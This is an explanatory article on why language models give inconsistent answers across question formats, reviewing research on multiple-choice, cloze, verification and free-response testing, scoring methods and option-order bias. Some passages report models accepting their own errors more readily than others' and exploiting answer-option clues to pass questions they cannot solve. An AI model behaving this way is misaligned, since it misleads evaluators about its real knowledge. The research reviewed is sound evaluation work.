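# Why language models answer the same question differently in different formats

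## What does it mean to ask a language model the same question in different formats?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. People use such models, through assistants like ChatGPT, to look up facts, check claims and answer exam questions. A model can give inconsistent answers to what a person would regard as a single question. For example, it may name the right city when a user asks for a country's capital, but pick the wrong city from a list of four and label a true statement about the capital false. The query format is the form of a question rather than its content. Research on query formats measures how often a change of format changes the answer, and tries to find out why. Much of the debate is about whether the model stores a single record of a fact, which it retrieves imperfectly in every format, or several records that serve different formats.

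### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build up an answer. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how to get a model to answer a question this way by writing the question, adding "A:" after it and seeing which tokens become likely.

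The probabilities start out as raw scores called logits. The program converts them with the formula

p(token) = exp(score / τ) / (sum of exp(score / τ) over all tokens)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a score of 2 and "Sydney" a score of 1, with every other token far behind. At temperature 1 Canberra then gets a probability of 73 percent and Sydney 27 percent. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens this to 88 and 12; a temperature of 2 flattens it to 62 and 38. The program can always take the likeliest token, which yields Canberra every time. It can also draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then roughly one answer in four is Sydney.

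Researchers often express such preferences as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so even odds give zero. In the example, the log-odds of Canberra are ln(0.73/0.27), or 1, which equals the gap between the two scores. The scale is convenient because a constant leaning, say towards the word "true", shifts the log-odds of every question by the same amount.

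Pretraining, the main phase of training, teaches a model only to continue text, and on the web a question is often followed by another question. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, in which the model trains on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. It learns to respond to a question with an answer, to lettered options with a letter, and to "true or false?" with one of those two words. A model may learn some of these conventions better than others, so it can get a quiz question wrong because of the format even when it knows the answer.

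Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and every token of the reasoning becomes part of the input for what follows. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces a case in which a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had to name the city that contains the Sydney Opera House. The model described Sydney as "the capital" while listing Australian cities, then rejected Sydney as the answer and settled on Petersham, a suburb.

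### One fact in five formats

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Australia, capital-of, Canberra). A format is a way of turning the triplet into a prompt, and the triplet stays the same across formats. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) wrote prompts for each triplet in six formats, with ten wordings per format. Most of those formats fall under the five below, where an easy mistake is to answer Sydney, which is bigger and more famous than Canberra.

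| Format | Example prompt | What the model must output | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | What is the capital of Australia? | Text of its own | The text gives Canberra as the answer |
| Cloze | The capital of Australia is ___ | The missing word, or a probability for each candidate word | "Canberra" appears, or outranks the other candidates |
| Multiple choice | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth | A letter | B |
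| Verification | The capital of Australia is Canberra. True or false? | One of two words | "True" here, and "false" when the sentence has Sydney |
| Probability | How likely is it that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | A number | No single number; see below |

Free response is the hardest of these to mark. The answer "Canberra, though many people assume Sydney" is correct but contains both cities, so matching words can mislead. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had three other language models judge each free answer and took the majority verdict. Human markers agreed with the automatic scoring on about 95 percent of a sample of 200 responses. That is accurate enough for large averages, but some apparent disagreements between formats are marking errors.

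Cloze has two versions. In one, the model fills the gap itself. In the other, the tester supplies candidate answers, computes the probability that the model gives each one as a completion, and takes the highest. An exam question with the same four cities as options can therefore be scored as either cloze or multiple choice. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, distinguishes the two formulations by what they score, which is the label in multiple choice and the text of each answer in cloze. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two across 22 models, notes that cloze scoring treats each candidate independently. Sydney and Canberra therefore never appear together in a cloze prompt. A multiple-choice prompt lists both, and the model must also connect its preferred city to the right letter.

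Guessing scores zero in free response but averages 25 percent on four-option questions, where a model's choice can also depend on an option's position as well as its content. Elhelo and colleagues address both problems by adjusting scores for chance and placing the correct option in each of the four positions.

In verification, a model judges whether a proposed answer is true. Asked about the capital of Australia, it can err by rejecting "Canberra" or by accepting "Sydney", and a model that replies "true" to everything makes only the second mistake. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore subtracts the score a model would get from a trivial strategy such as always replying "true". If nine claims in ten are true, a model must score above 90 percent before its verdicts are evidence of knowledge. The choice of false answer also matters, according to the paper, since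 "Banana" is much easier to reject than another country's capital. And a model that correctly replies "false" to "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" may still not know that the capital is Canberra.

Testers can get a probability from a model in two ways. They can ask the model to write a number, such as "90 percent", or they can measure P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct. The two probabilities may differ. A probability for a single question can't be marked right or wrong as an answer can, although a high probability that Sydney is the capital of Australia is a bad sign. Testers therefore look at many questions together. Of all the claims to which a model gives 70 percent, about 70 percent should be true.

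The five prompts may not all ask the same thing. Some exam questions lose their meaning without the answer options ("Which of these cities is furthest south?"), and others gain several acceptable answers. Liu and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of four language models judged that it could be rewritten without this kind of problem. Human annotators then checked a sample of the rewrites and found the meaning unchanged in about 98 percent of their judgements, but the intended answer unchanged in only about 92 percent. Some of the inconsistency in any such experiment therefore comes from the researchers' rewriting.

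### Three kinds of disagreement

The difference in average accuracy between formats is the easiest result to report but the least informative. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in free response and 70 right in multiple choice, the number it gets right in both formats could be anything from 40 to 70. Liu and colleagues use this point to argue for comparing formats item by item. This comparison gives item-level agreement, which is how often two formats produce matching results on the same question.

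Two answers can count as matching even when they differ. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares a model's answer to a short question about a fact with its answer to a longer query that includes it, and counts the two as aligned when both are correct or both are incorrect. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in one format and Melbourne in the other would therefore count as aligned.

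A model can also answer differently when the prompt stays the same. With the 73 and 27 percent probabilities from the earlier example, two random draws from the same prompt would give different cities 39 percent of the time. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B-instruct averaged 61.6 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between repetitions, but it chose the same letter at least nine times out of ten on only half of the questions. Three larger models did so on 87 to 98 percent of questions at the same temperature, so larger models answer more consistently, at least for multiple choice.

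Setting the temperature to 0, so that the program always takes the top token, removes most of this variation but not all. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in roughly 24 percent of repeated runs of gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, and in about 9 percent for the smaller llama3.1-8b. Most of the words stayed the same from run to run, so much of this variation is rephrasing. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the variation that remains at temperature 0 affects the few items on which two options score almost equally. A change of format is also most likely to change the answer on those items, and an experiment in which each question is asked only once per format cannot show whether a different answer came from the format or from variation between runs.

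A change in wording can also be mistaken for a change in format. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on invented countries and capitals, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The trained model produced the right capital 99.5 percent of the time after "The capital of X is" but never after "- Capital of X:", though both are cloze prompts. This case is extreme because the model had seen the new facts in only one sentence pattern, but it shows why careful studies use several wordings per format. Liu and colleagues count a model as succeeding in a format only if it answers at least two of three paraphrases correctly.

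### Looking inside the model

Answers alone may not show what a model has stored, so researchers also study its activations, the numbers the network computes between prompt and output. They train small classifiers, called probes, to read information from these activations, such as whether the statement in the prompt is true. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses such a classifier to test whether models encode more facts than they express. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations, and a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in producing the answer.

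Researchers test for causes by intervening on the network. In ablation, they switch off parts of it, usually by setting their activations to zero, and see which abilities suffer. If a model can then no longer pick Canberra from a list but still writes it in free response, those parts matter for multiple choice but not for free response. In patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another. They might copy activations from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is" and check whether the output changes from Paris to Rome. Elhelo and colleagues use a variant in which they replace the country's name with meaningless characters, so that the model cannot answer, and then restore selected activations from an intact run to see whether the answer returns.

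### Three accounts of why formats disagree

A model might complete "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra and then pick Sydney from a list of four options. Jang and colleagues describe two possible explanations for a failure like this. The model may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may not have learned to retrieve it through that form of request. Researchers have developed these possibilities into three accounts.

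According to the **shared-knowledge account**, a model draws on the same stored information in every format, and formats differ only in the noise and bias they add. Format noise is random variation, while format bias is a systematic leaning towards "yes" or towards option A. For example, if the stored information slightly favours Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital, a strong enough bias towards option A will make the model choose whichever city is listed first.

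**The graded-access account** also assumes one store, but holds that some formats need a fact to be stored more strongly than others do. Psychologists of memory have long made a similar distinction between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. Davidson and colleagues argue that the asymmetry should be larger in language models, because a verdict is a choice between a couple of tokens, while a free answer requires the right sequence out of the whole vocabulary. They propose that verifying a fact and producing it require different minimum amounts of exposure in training. A model whose training text rarely mentioned Canberra might then accept it as Australia's capital when given the name, but still write "Sydney" when it has to produce the name itself.

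According to **the separate-knowledge account**, a model uses at least partly different stored information about the same fact in different formats. Elhelo and colleagues contrast language models with a well-designed database, where every query about France's capital draws on the same record. They describe a model as more like a collection of databases, one for each kind of task. Training that makes a model more likely to name Canberra as Australia's capital in running sentences could then leave the information it uses for multiple choice unchanged.

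The accounts predict different patterns of right and wrong answers across many questions, and they have different consequences for testing. If the shared-knowledge account is right, one format can stand in for the rest, provided the tester can estimate and correct for its noise and bias. If the graded-access account is right, a good multiple-choice score may overstate what the model can tell a user who asks an open question. If the separate-knowledge account is right, no format can substitute for another. Elhelo and colleagues add that when developers try to correct or delete a fact using a single format, the old fact may survive in the others.

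The choice also affects what it means to say that a model believes something. The same problem arises with people. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but cannot name her when asked who lives in 23-H. If Jack believes that she lives there, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of his mind must list which information is available under which conditions of asking. They deliberately leave open what mechanism explains these differences. A reply, *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, distinguishes two possibilities. A person's beliefs may be divided into distinct states, or the person may have limits in processing a single representation.

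A list of this kind would fit a language model under any of the three accounts, but "believes" would mean something different in each. If formats share one store, "the model believes that Canberra is the capital" can be simply true or false, and some formats give better evidence for it than others. If they do not, the sentence is incomplete until someone adds which format it applies to.

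## How often do models contradict themselves across formats?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2024) measures how common such contradictions are. The paper treats a model as a generator when it writes an answer and as a validator when it judges a proposed one. A generator–validator gap is a mismatch between the answers a model writes and the answers it judges correct.

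### Having a model judge its own answers

The simplest test, asking a model whether its own answer is correct, would give a perfect score to a model that approves everything. Li and colleagues therefore have the model write both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so that it can't pass by always giving the same verdict. For an arithmetic problem such as 89541 − 9374, a second prompt shows one of the two answers and asks whether it is true or false. The model is consistent if it replies "True" to the answer it offered as correct and "False" to the one it offered as wrong. For trivia questions, the second prompt lists both answers as options A and B in random order. Asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, one model wrote "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as a misleading one, so to be consistent it had to choose Walter.

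The consistency score is the percentage of cases in which the two steps match, and random verdicts would score 50 percent. Scoring needs no answer key, so a model that gave John as the correct name and then chose John would also be consistent, even if John were wrong.

The other tasks were changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, rewriting a sentence in a given style, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, and keeping to an assigned persona when the task conflicts with it. In June 2023, average consistency was 75.8 percent for GPT-4 (version 0613), 79.1 percent for GPT-3.5 and 59.9 percent for the open model Alpaca-30B. GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3 percent of trivia questions but only 52 percent of persona items, so its average understates its consistency on factual questions. GPT-3.5 scored higher overall mainly because it often declined the persona task and named its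 persona in the refusal, which made the validator's task easy.

Consistency also depends on the validator's format. Alpaca-30B was consistent on 79.9 percent of trivia questions when it chose between its two answers, but on only 51.3 percent when it judged a single answer true or false. Choosing between two answers only requires a preference for one of them, while a true-or-false judgment also depends on how readily the model answers "true". A model that always answered "true" would score 50 percent.

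Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B only on the cases in which its two steps had matched. After three rounds, its consistency on the trivia choice task had risen from 79.9 to 96.4 percent, but the score for its answers had risen only from 66.3 to 67.5. A model can evidently become more consistent without learning many more facts. With true-or-false verdicts, the training raised consistency by only three points.

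Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a broader set of tests on ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested concepts, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction, rather than single facts. In each of twelve tests a model produces something with a specified property and then judges whether its output has that property. They rescale the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

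adjusted consistency = (measured agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The ten models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce a valid example of a concept and then judge it, and 0.78 when they had to list true attributes of an example and then confirm them. In one failure on the second task, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that the line had all of these attributes.

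Models did worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.16 respectively, so GPT-5.2's score in this sample is not distinguishable from chance. The error may occur in either step. If the model accidentally leaves a correct option in the question, choosing that option is the right answer to the question it wrote.

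So newer models still contradict themselves, but their results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 76 percent because the tests were different. On factual questions, Davidson and colleagues find that frontier models still check answers more reliably than they produce them.

### One question in four formats

Generator–validator tests compare two formats at a time, using material the model generates. Liu and colleagues instead took existing questions with known answers and put each one to a model in four formats. They started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six Chinese and English benchmarks, which range from school exams to graduate-level science, and kept the 30,669 that still make sense without their answer options.

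One language model then rewrote each question as multiple choice, verification, cloze and free response, with three paraphrases per format. Two other models reviewed each rewrite, and a fourth decided when they disagreed. This left 11,842 questions, or 142,104 prompts. Human annotators checked a sample on five criteria, and the lowest score, 90.7 percent, was for whether the rewritten question made sense on its own. Liu and colleagues kept 2,366 of the questions for testing and used the rest for training.

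Counting a format as solved when the model gets at least two of its three paraphrases right, Liu and colleagues define three measures:

- pass@4 is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of the four formats.
- pass^4 is the share that it solves in all four.
- Cross-format robustness is pass^4 divided by pass@4. It is the probability that a model solves a question in every format, given that it solves it in at least one.

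| Model | pass@4 | pass^4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| GLM4-32B | 89.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0% | 15.3% | 20.7% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Larger models are more robust, but even for GLM4-32B, fewer than a third of its solvable questions are solved in every format.

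These ratios exaggerate the inconsistency somewhat. A model that guessed at random would solve half of the questions in the verification format, so pass@4 includes many questions that the model got right by luck. Pass^4 also can't exceed the model's accuracy in its hardest format. GLM4-9B solved 62.6 percent of questions in verification, 47.7 percent in multiple choice, 26.6 percent in free response and 24.8 percent in cloze, so its pass^4 could be at most 24.8 percent. If success in one format had no bearing on success in another, its pass^4 would be about 2 percent, the product of the four accuracies. The measured 12.1 percent is roughly midway between the two, so the sets of questions solved in each format overlap a good deal but far from completely.

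Of the questions that GLM4-9B solved in multiple choice, the same figures show that it solved only about a quarter in all four formats. The share is 19 percent for verification, which is unsurprising given how easy it is to guess. More surprisingly, it is only 45 percent for free response, where the model has to write the answer itself.

Training GLM4-9B on all four formats raised its pass^4 to 19.6 percent. Extra training on multiple choice alone raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7 to 53.2 percent but left pass^4 at 12.1 percent.

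### A fact on its own and inside a longer answer

A model that correctly gives Einstein's date of birth when asked for it on its own may get the date wrong in an account of his life. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tests for this with 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. The model answers five factual questions about each topic one at a time, each in a single sentence, and separately answers one longer query that asks for all five facts. Another language model marks the answers. It agreed with a human annotator on 92 percent of the short answers and 95 percent of the long ones.

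The 16 models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Most got between 30 and 50 percent of the facts right in either format, and almost all did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, results in the two formats matched (both right or both wrong) on 73 to 78 percent of facts. Two unrelated sets of answers, each 40 percent accurate, would match on 52 percent.

In most of the matches, the model was wrong in both formats. The study subtracts the share of facts a model gets wrong in both formats from the share it gets right in both, and the result was negative for all 16 models, ranging from −0.01 to −0.51. A model with a result of −0.51 and 75 percent alignment would get about 12 percent of facts right in both formats and 63 percent wrong in both. Alignment was high mostly because these models knew little about the topics.

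When the formats disagreed, the short answer was usually right and the long one wrong. Accuracy in long answers also depended on the order of the facts in the query, falling from 51.3 percent for the first fact to 30.1 percent for the fifth. It rose to 57 percent after four correct answers in a row and dropped to 24 percent after three consecutive errors. The study calls this momentum and interprets it as a sign that early errors lead to later ones. Some of it may reflect the choice of topics, since a model that has just got four facts right is probably writing about a well-known subject.

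The study also switched off parts of the models one at a time to see which ones each answer relied on. Short and long answers relied on more similar parts when they matched than when they didn't. A classifier given only these similarities scored 0.85 at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that a model sometimes reaches the same fact by different routes, but a wrong answer may also use different parts simply because it is a different answer.

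### Frontier models in 2026

Tests of stronger models mostly compare multiple choice with free response. The largest gap comes from a specialised test, *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026), which asked models 1,365 questions about the physics and operation of MRI scanners, first with answer options and then without. GPT-5.4 fell from 97.1 to 60.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 from 96.6 to 61.1. On questions about operating one manufacturer's scanners, the models tested in both formats scored about 90 percent with options and between 14 and 30 percent without.

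Radau reports only average accuracy, but the averages set a minimum for disagreement. GPT-5.4 was marked right on 97.1 percent of questions in multiple choice and 60.3 percent in free answers, so its results must differ on at least 36.8 percent of them. Marking errors account for part of this gap. A human check of 136 free answers from another of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the automatic marker had wrongly rejected 13 and wrongly accepted one. Errors at that rate would explain about a quarter of GPT-5.4's gap. The multiple-choice scores may also be too high, because in 85 percent of the questions the correct option was more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one.

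The gap also appears when a model can look up the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's news. Over 850 paired items, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average in free response than in multiple choice, and 11 to 13 points lower for the best systems. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so poor memory of the facts can't explain the drop.

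Two studies report results for individual questions, but both test more than factual recall. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tests how well models understand long recordings. Across five closed models, the model clearly passed in both formats in 21 percent of cases and clearly failed in both in 15 percent. It passed only in multiple choice in 19 percent and only in free response in 6 percent. In the remaining 39 percent, the free answer earned partial credit, so whether the formats agree depends on how much credit counts as a pass.

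Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, put six real patient cases to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, once as multiple choice and once as free response. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed in one format and failed in the other. In 10 of those 16, only the free-response answer passed, so removing the options doesn't always make a question harder. But one case, about the cervical spine, accounts for 6 of those 10. The graders also failed correct multiple-choice answers if the reasoning behind them was wrong. Each comparison used only one conversation per format, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

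### What a disagreement rate can and cannot mean

The rate of disagreement between formats has to be compared with a baseline of how often a model changes its answer when a question is repeated in the same format. In MRI-Eval, two multiple-choice runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on only 17 of the 1,365 questions, so random variation in the multiple-choice answers can't explain a gap of 37 points. Results varied more in Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests. They repeated 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92.3 percent of the runs gave the most common result. A fair baseline should also include how often answers change when the question is paraphrased.

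Two formats of unequal difficulty must produce different results on some questions, even without any noise. If a model gets 90 percent of questions right in multiple choice and 60 percent in free response, its results will differ on at least 30 percent of the questions. This minimum occurs when every question it gets right in free response is also right in multiple choice. The results can differ on as many as 50 percent of the questions, if the model gets 10 percent right only in free response and 40 percent right only in multiple choice.

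A model's agreement with itself is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears, because a model can consistently accept its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70 to 90 percent of comparable errors of its own.

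Similarly, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent of their ten models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified in AI answers, even after controlling for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, though, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on it. One possible explanation is a tendency to say yes, which would raise a model's score on tests that reward it for approving its own output and might also lead it to accept flawed reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

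For similar reasons, the rate of disagreement can't show whether a model uses the same stored knowledge across formats. A model with a single weak record of a fact could contradict itself often because of format bias alone. A model with a separate record for each format could still give almost perfectly consistent answers about the capital of France, because its training text states that fact often enough for it to learn the fact separately in each format.

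## Why do multiple-choice, cloze and free answers come apart?

A model's score depends on what it knows and on how the tester turns its output into an answer. Some contradictions between formats come from that conversion. Others arise because a list of options gives the model information that an open question doesn't.

### How testers score each format

In first-token scoring, a program takes a multiple-choice answer from the model's probabilities without having the model write anything. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and picks the highest. The model also gives some probability to spaces and to words that open an explanation, so many testers divide each letter's probability by the total for all four. If B gets 0.30 and the other three letters get 0.20 between them, B's share is 60 percent. *What Single-Prompt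 Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that neither the original probability nor the share measures the answer a model gives after writing out its reasoning.

The tester can instead let the model reply and look for the chosen letter in the text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with reading the letter probabilities at the first token, using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The two methods gave different results on 51.4 percent of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 9.0 percent for the stronger Mixtral-8x7b. Llama's accuracy was 41.0 percent when scored on its written answers and 34.9 percent when scored on its first tokens. A chat model often starts with "Sure" or refuses to answer, so the letter probabilities at the first token describe a reply it was not going to give.

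First-token scoring is also sensitive to the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B grade-school science questions using twelve differently worded prompts. When they scored the model by the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent. When another language model judged the written replies instead, accuracy stayed close to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

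In cloze scoring, the program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an option, which penalises long answers. An option with four tokens at 0.5 each scores about 0.06, lower than a single-token option at 0.2. Testers therefore often compare the average log-probability per token.

Free answers need a marker, which can be a program that matches strings or another language model. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested several scoring methods on hard competition mathematics, where software can verify written answers reliably. Each method was scored on its agreement with that software, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that compared the written answer with a reference answer scored at least 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option on problems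 it could not solve without seeing the options. Cloze scored 0.07; these problems take several steps of working, which cloze scoring does not allow.

### What a list of options adds

The simplest addition is luck. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing. A model that gets 70 percent right with four options would get (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 60 percent, right without guessing. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the same correction question by question, so it can mix questions with different numbers of options. On a four-option question, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1/3.

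The correction fails when a model doesn't guess blindly on every question it can't answer. Suppose a model knows 40 percent of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question. It will get half of those right and also score 70 percent. Another model may know 65 percent, hold a false belief on 15 percent (that Sydney is Australia's capital, say) and guess blindly on the remaining 20 percent. It also scores 70 percent. The correction gives 60 percent in both cases, which is too high for the first model and too low for the second.

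It also can't identify the lucky answers, but repeating the question helps. According to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), a model guessing at random among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. But a model that leans towards B will keep guessing B, so the tester should also change the order of the options. Another remedy, used in human exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers and let candidates leave questions blank. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) suggests that this would also reward models that recognise what they don't know.

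The options may contain clues to the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU it was right 39 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it was right 41 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and these were evidently easy to tell from the right ones. Training a model to exploit clues shows that they exist, but not that models use them in an ordinary test.

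Some models do well from the options alone, even without such training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that twelve models given only the options all beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on the science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one item by picking a car engine, the only object not found in a kitchen, and failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

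Other successes depended on knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a list of Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. In some of Balepur and colleagues' trials, the model tried to work out the missing question. On the science questions, its guess matched the original 83 percent of the time when it chose the right option and 9 percent when it chose a wrong one. This finding relies on the models' written reasoning, which the researchers treat as soft evidence, and they can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Clues are also avoidable. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found none in the four-option version of LEXam, a legal benchmark, and attributes this to how its options are written.

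A list of options can also remind a model of an answer it would not have produced, or show that it has made a mistake. Chandak and colleagues observed that models often solve a multiple-choice question as if it were open and try again if their result is not among the options, a check they don't have in free response. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when the researchers removed the options. They had already excluded questions that make no sense without options or have several correct answers, which made up more than half of the combined question pool.

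A list of options may help partly because a rough answer can be matched to the closest one. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had GPT-4.1 mini answer each MMLU question without seeing the options, and then had a language model match the answer to one of them. Accuracy was 81.6 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for ordinary multiple choice. A vague or slightly wrong answer can earn full marks this way, because it only has to be closer to the right option than to the others. The matching step may also have corrected some answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model answers unaided.

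### Option order and preferred letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the correct answers in MMLU to a single position. The accuracy of llama-30B rose from 53.1 percent in the original order to 68.2 percent when every correct answer was A, and fell to 41.2 percent when every correct answer was D. On a sample with the correct answers spread evenly, the model chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent.

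Such a model might prefer the letter A or the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had gpt-3.5-turbo write out its chosen option. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0, whereas shuffling the letters left it at 5.1. This suggests a preference for letters. Models evidently differ in which preference dominates, since some others, including llama-30B, kept a strong preference for certain positions without the letters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports an aversion to the first option that persisted when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the usual labels.

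Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found the widest range of accuracy from reordering options, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They used the correct answers to pick the best and worst order for each question. GPT-4's accuracy on abstract algebra was 57 percent in the original order, 27 percent in the worst and 80 percent in the best. This range shows how far someone could manipulate the score, and ordinary reshuffling would change it much less. They conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options, so that a small preference for a position settles the choice.

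Recent studies mostly measure how many answers change. Hanna and Feng rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. Over the four rotations, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice on 20.3 percent of MMLU questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.5 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 54.7 percent. Stronger models change their answers less often. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that one reshuffling of questions from the US law school admission test changed 0.5 to 6.2 percent of answers for frontier models such as GPT-5, and 25 to 30 percent for small ones. GPT-5 got almost 99 percent of these questions right, which left few where its answer was likely to change.

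A changed answer may reflect bias, noise or both. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate them using the same rotations. A model that always chooses Canberra will pick each letter once over four rotations. A model that always chooses A will pick four different cities. Uneven letter counts can therefore come only from questions on which the answer changes, which gives an exact identity:

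unevenness of letter choices = share of questions that flip × unevenness among the flipping questions

Both kinds of unevenness are standard deviations of the letters' shares. Suppose one model flips on 40 percent of questions and, on those, picks A, B, C and D at rates of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent. Another flips on only 10 percent of questions but, on those, picks the letters at rates of 45, 25, 25 and 5 percent. Both have an overall unevenness of 1.4 points, though the first model is mostly inconsistent and the second mostly biased.

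Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped their answers much less often (the rank correlation was −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, although it doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips. The direction in which flipped answers leaned matched each model's preference for particular letters.

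The usual remedies act on different factors. Dividing out a model's estimated letter preference spread the flipped answers more evenly but left the number of flips almost unchanged. Combining each question's probabilities with those from the reverse order removed many of the flips. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points. Reasoning can also help only partly. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason first, its accuracy became nearly equal across positions, but it still flipped on 53 percent of questions.

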